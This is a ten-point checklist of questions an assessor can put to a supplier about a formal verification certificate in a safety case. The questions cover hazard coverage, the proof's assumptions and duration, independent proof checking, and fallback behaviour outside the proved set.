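An assessor who receives a certificate as part of a safety case can ask the supplier:

1. **Which hazard does the certificate address?** The supplier should be able to point to the step in the safety argument that would fail without it.
2. **What does the property mean in plain words?** Someone who knows the system should compare that description with the file the verifier read.
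3. **How much of real operation does the proved set cover?** Recorded data can answer this. If 4% of readings fall outside the set, the safety case needs separate evidence for that 4%.
4. **How many cases did the verifier leave open?** A report that gives only the proved cases hides the ones that need a monitor or a restriction on use.
5. **Who can check the proof?** The supplier should provide the files and settings for a second verifier, or a proof that a separate checker can confirm.
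6. **Does the proof apply to the program that will run?** The answer should cover preprocessing, number format and hardware, and list the changes that require a new proof.
7. **For a controller, what does the proof assume about the physical system?** The assumptions include sensor errors, delays, disturbances and how often the controller acts. Each needs measurements to support it.
8. **How long does the guarantee last?** A five-second reachability proof does not cover a ten-minute flight unless the supplier shows that the system returns to the proved starting set.
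9. **What happens outside the proved set?** The supplier should test the monitor and the fallback together, including the time the switch takes, and show that the fallback can handle an attacker who triggers it repeatedly.
10. **Could the backup fail for the same reason as the network?** Two networks trained on the same images, or two cameras in the same fog, should not count as independent.
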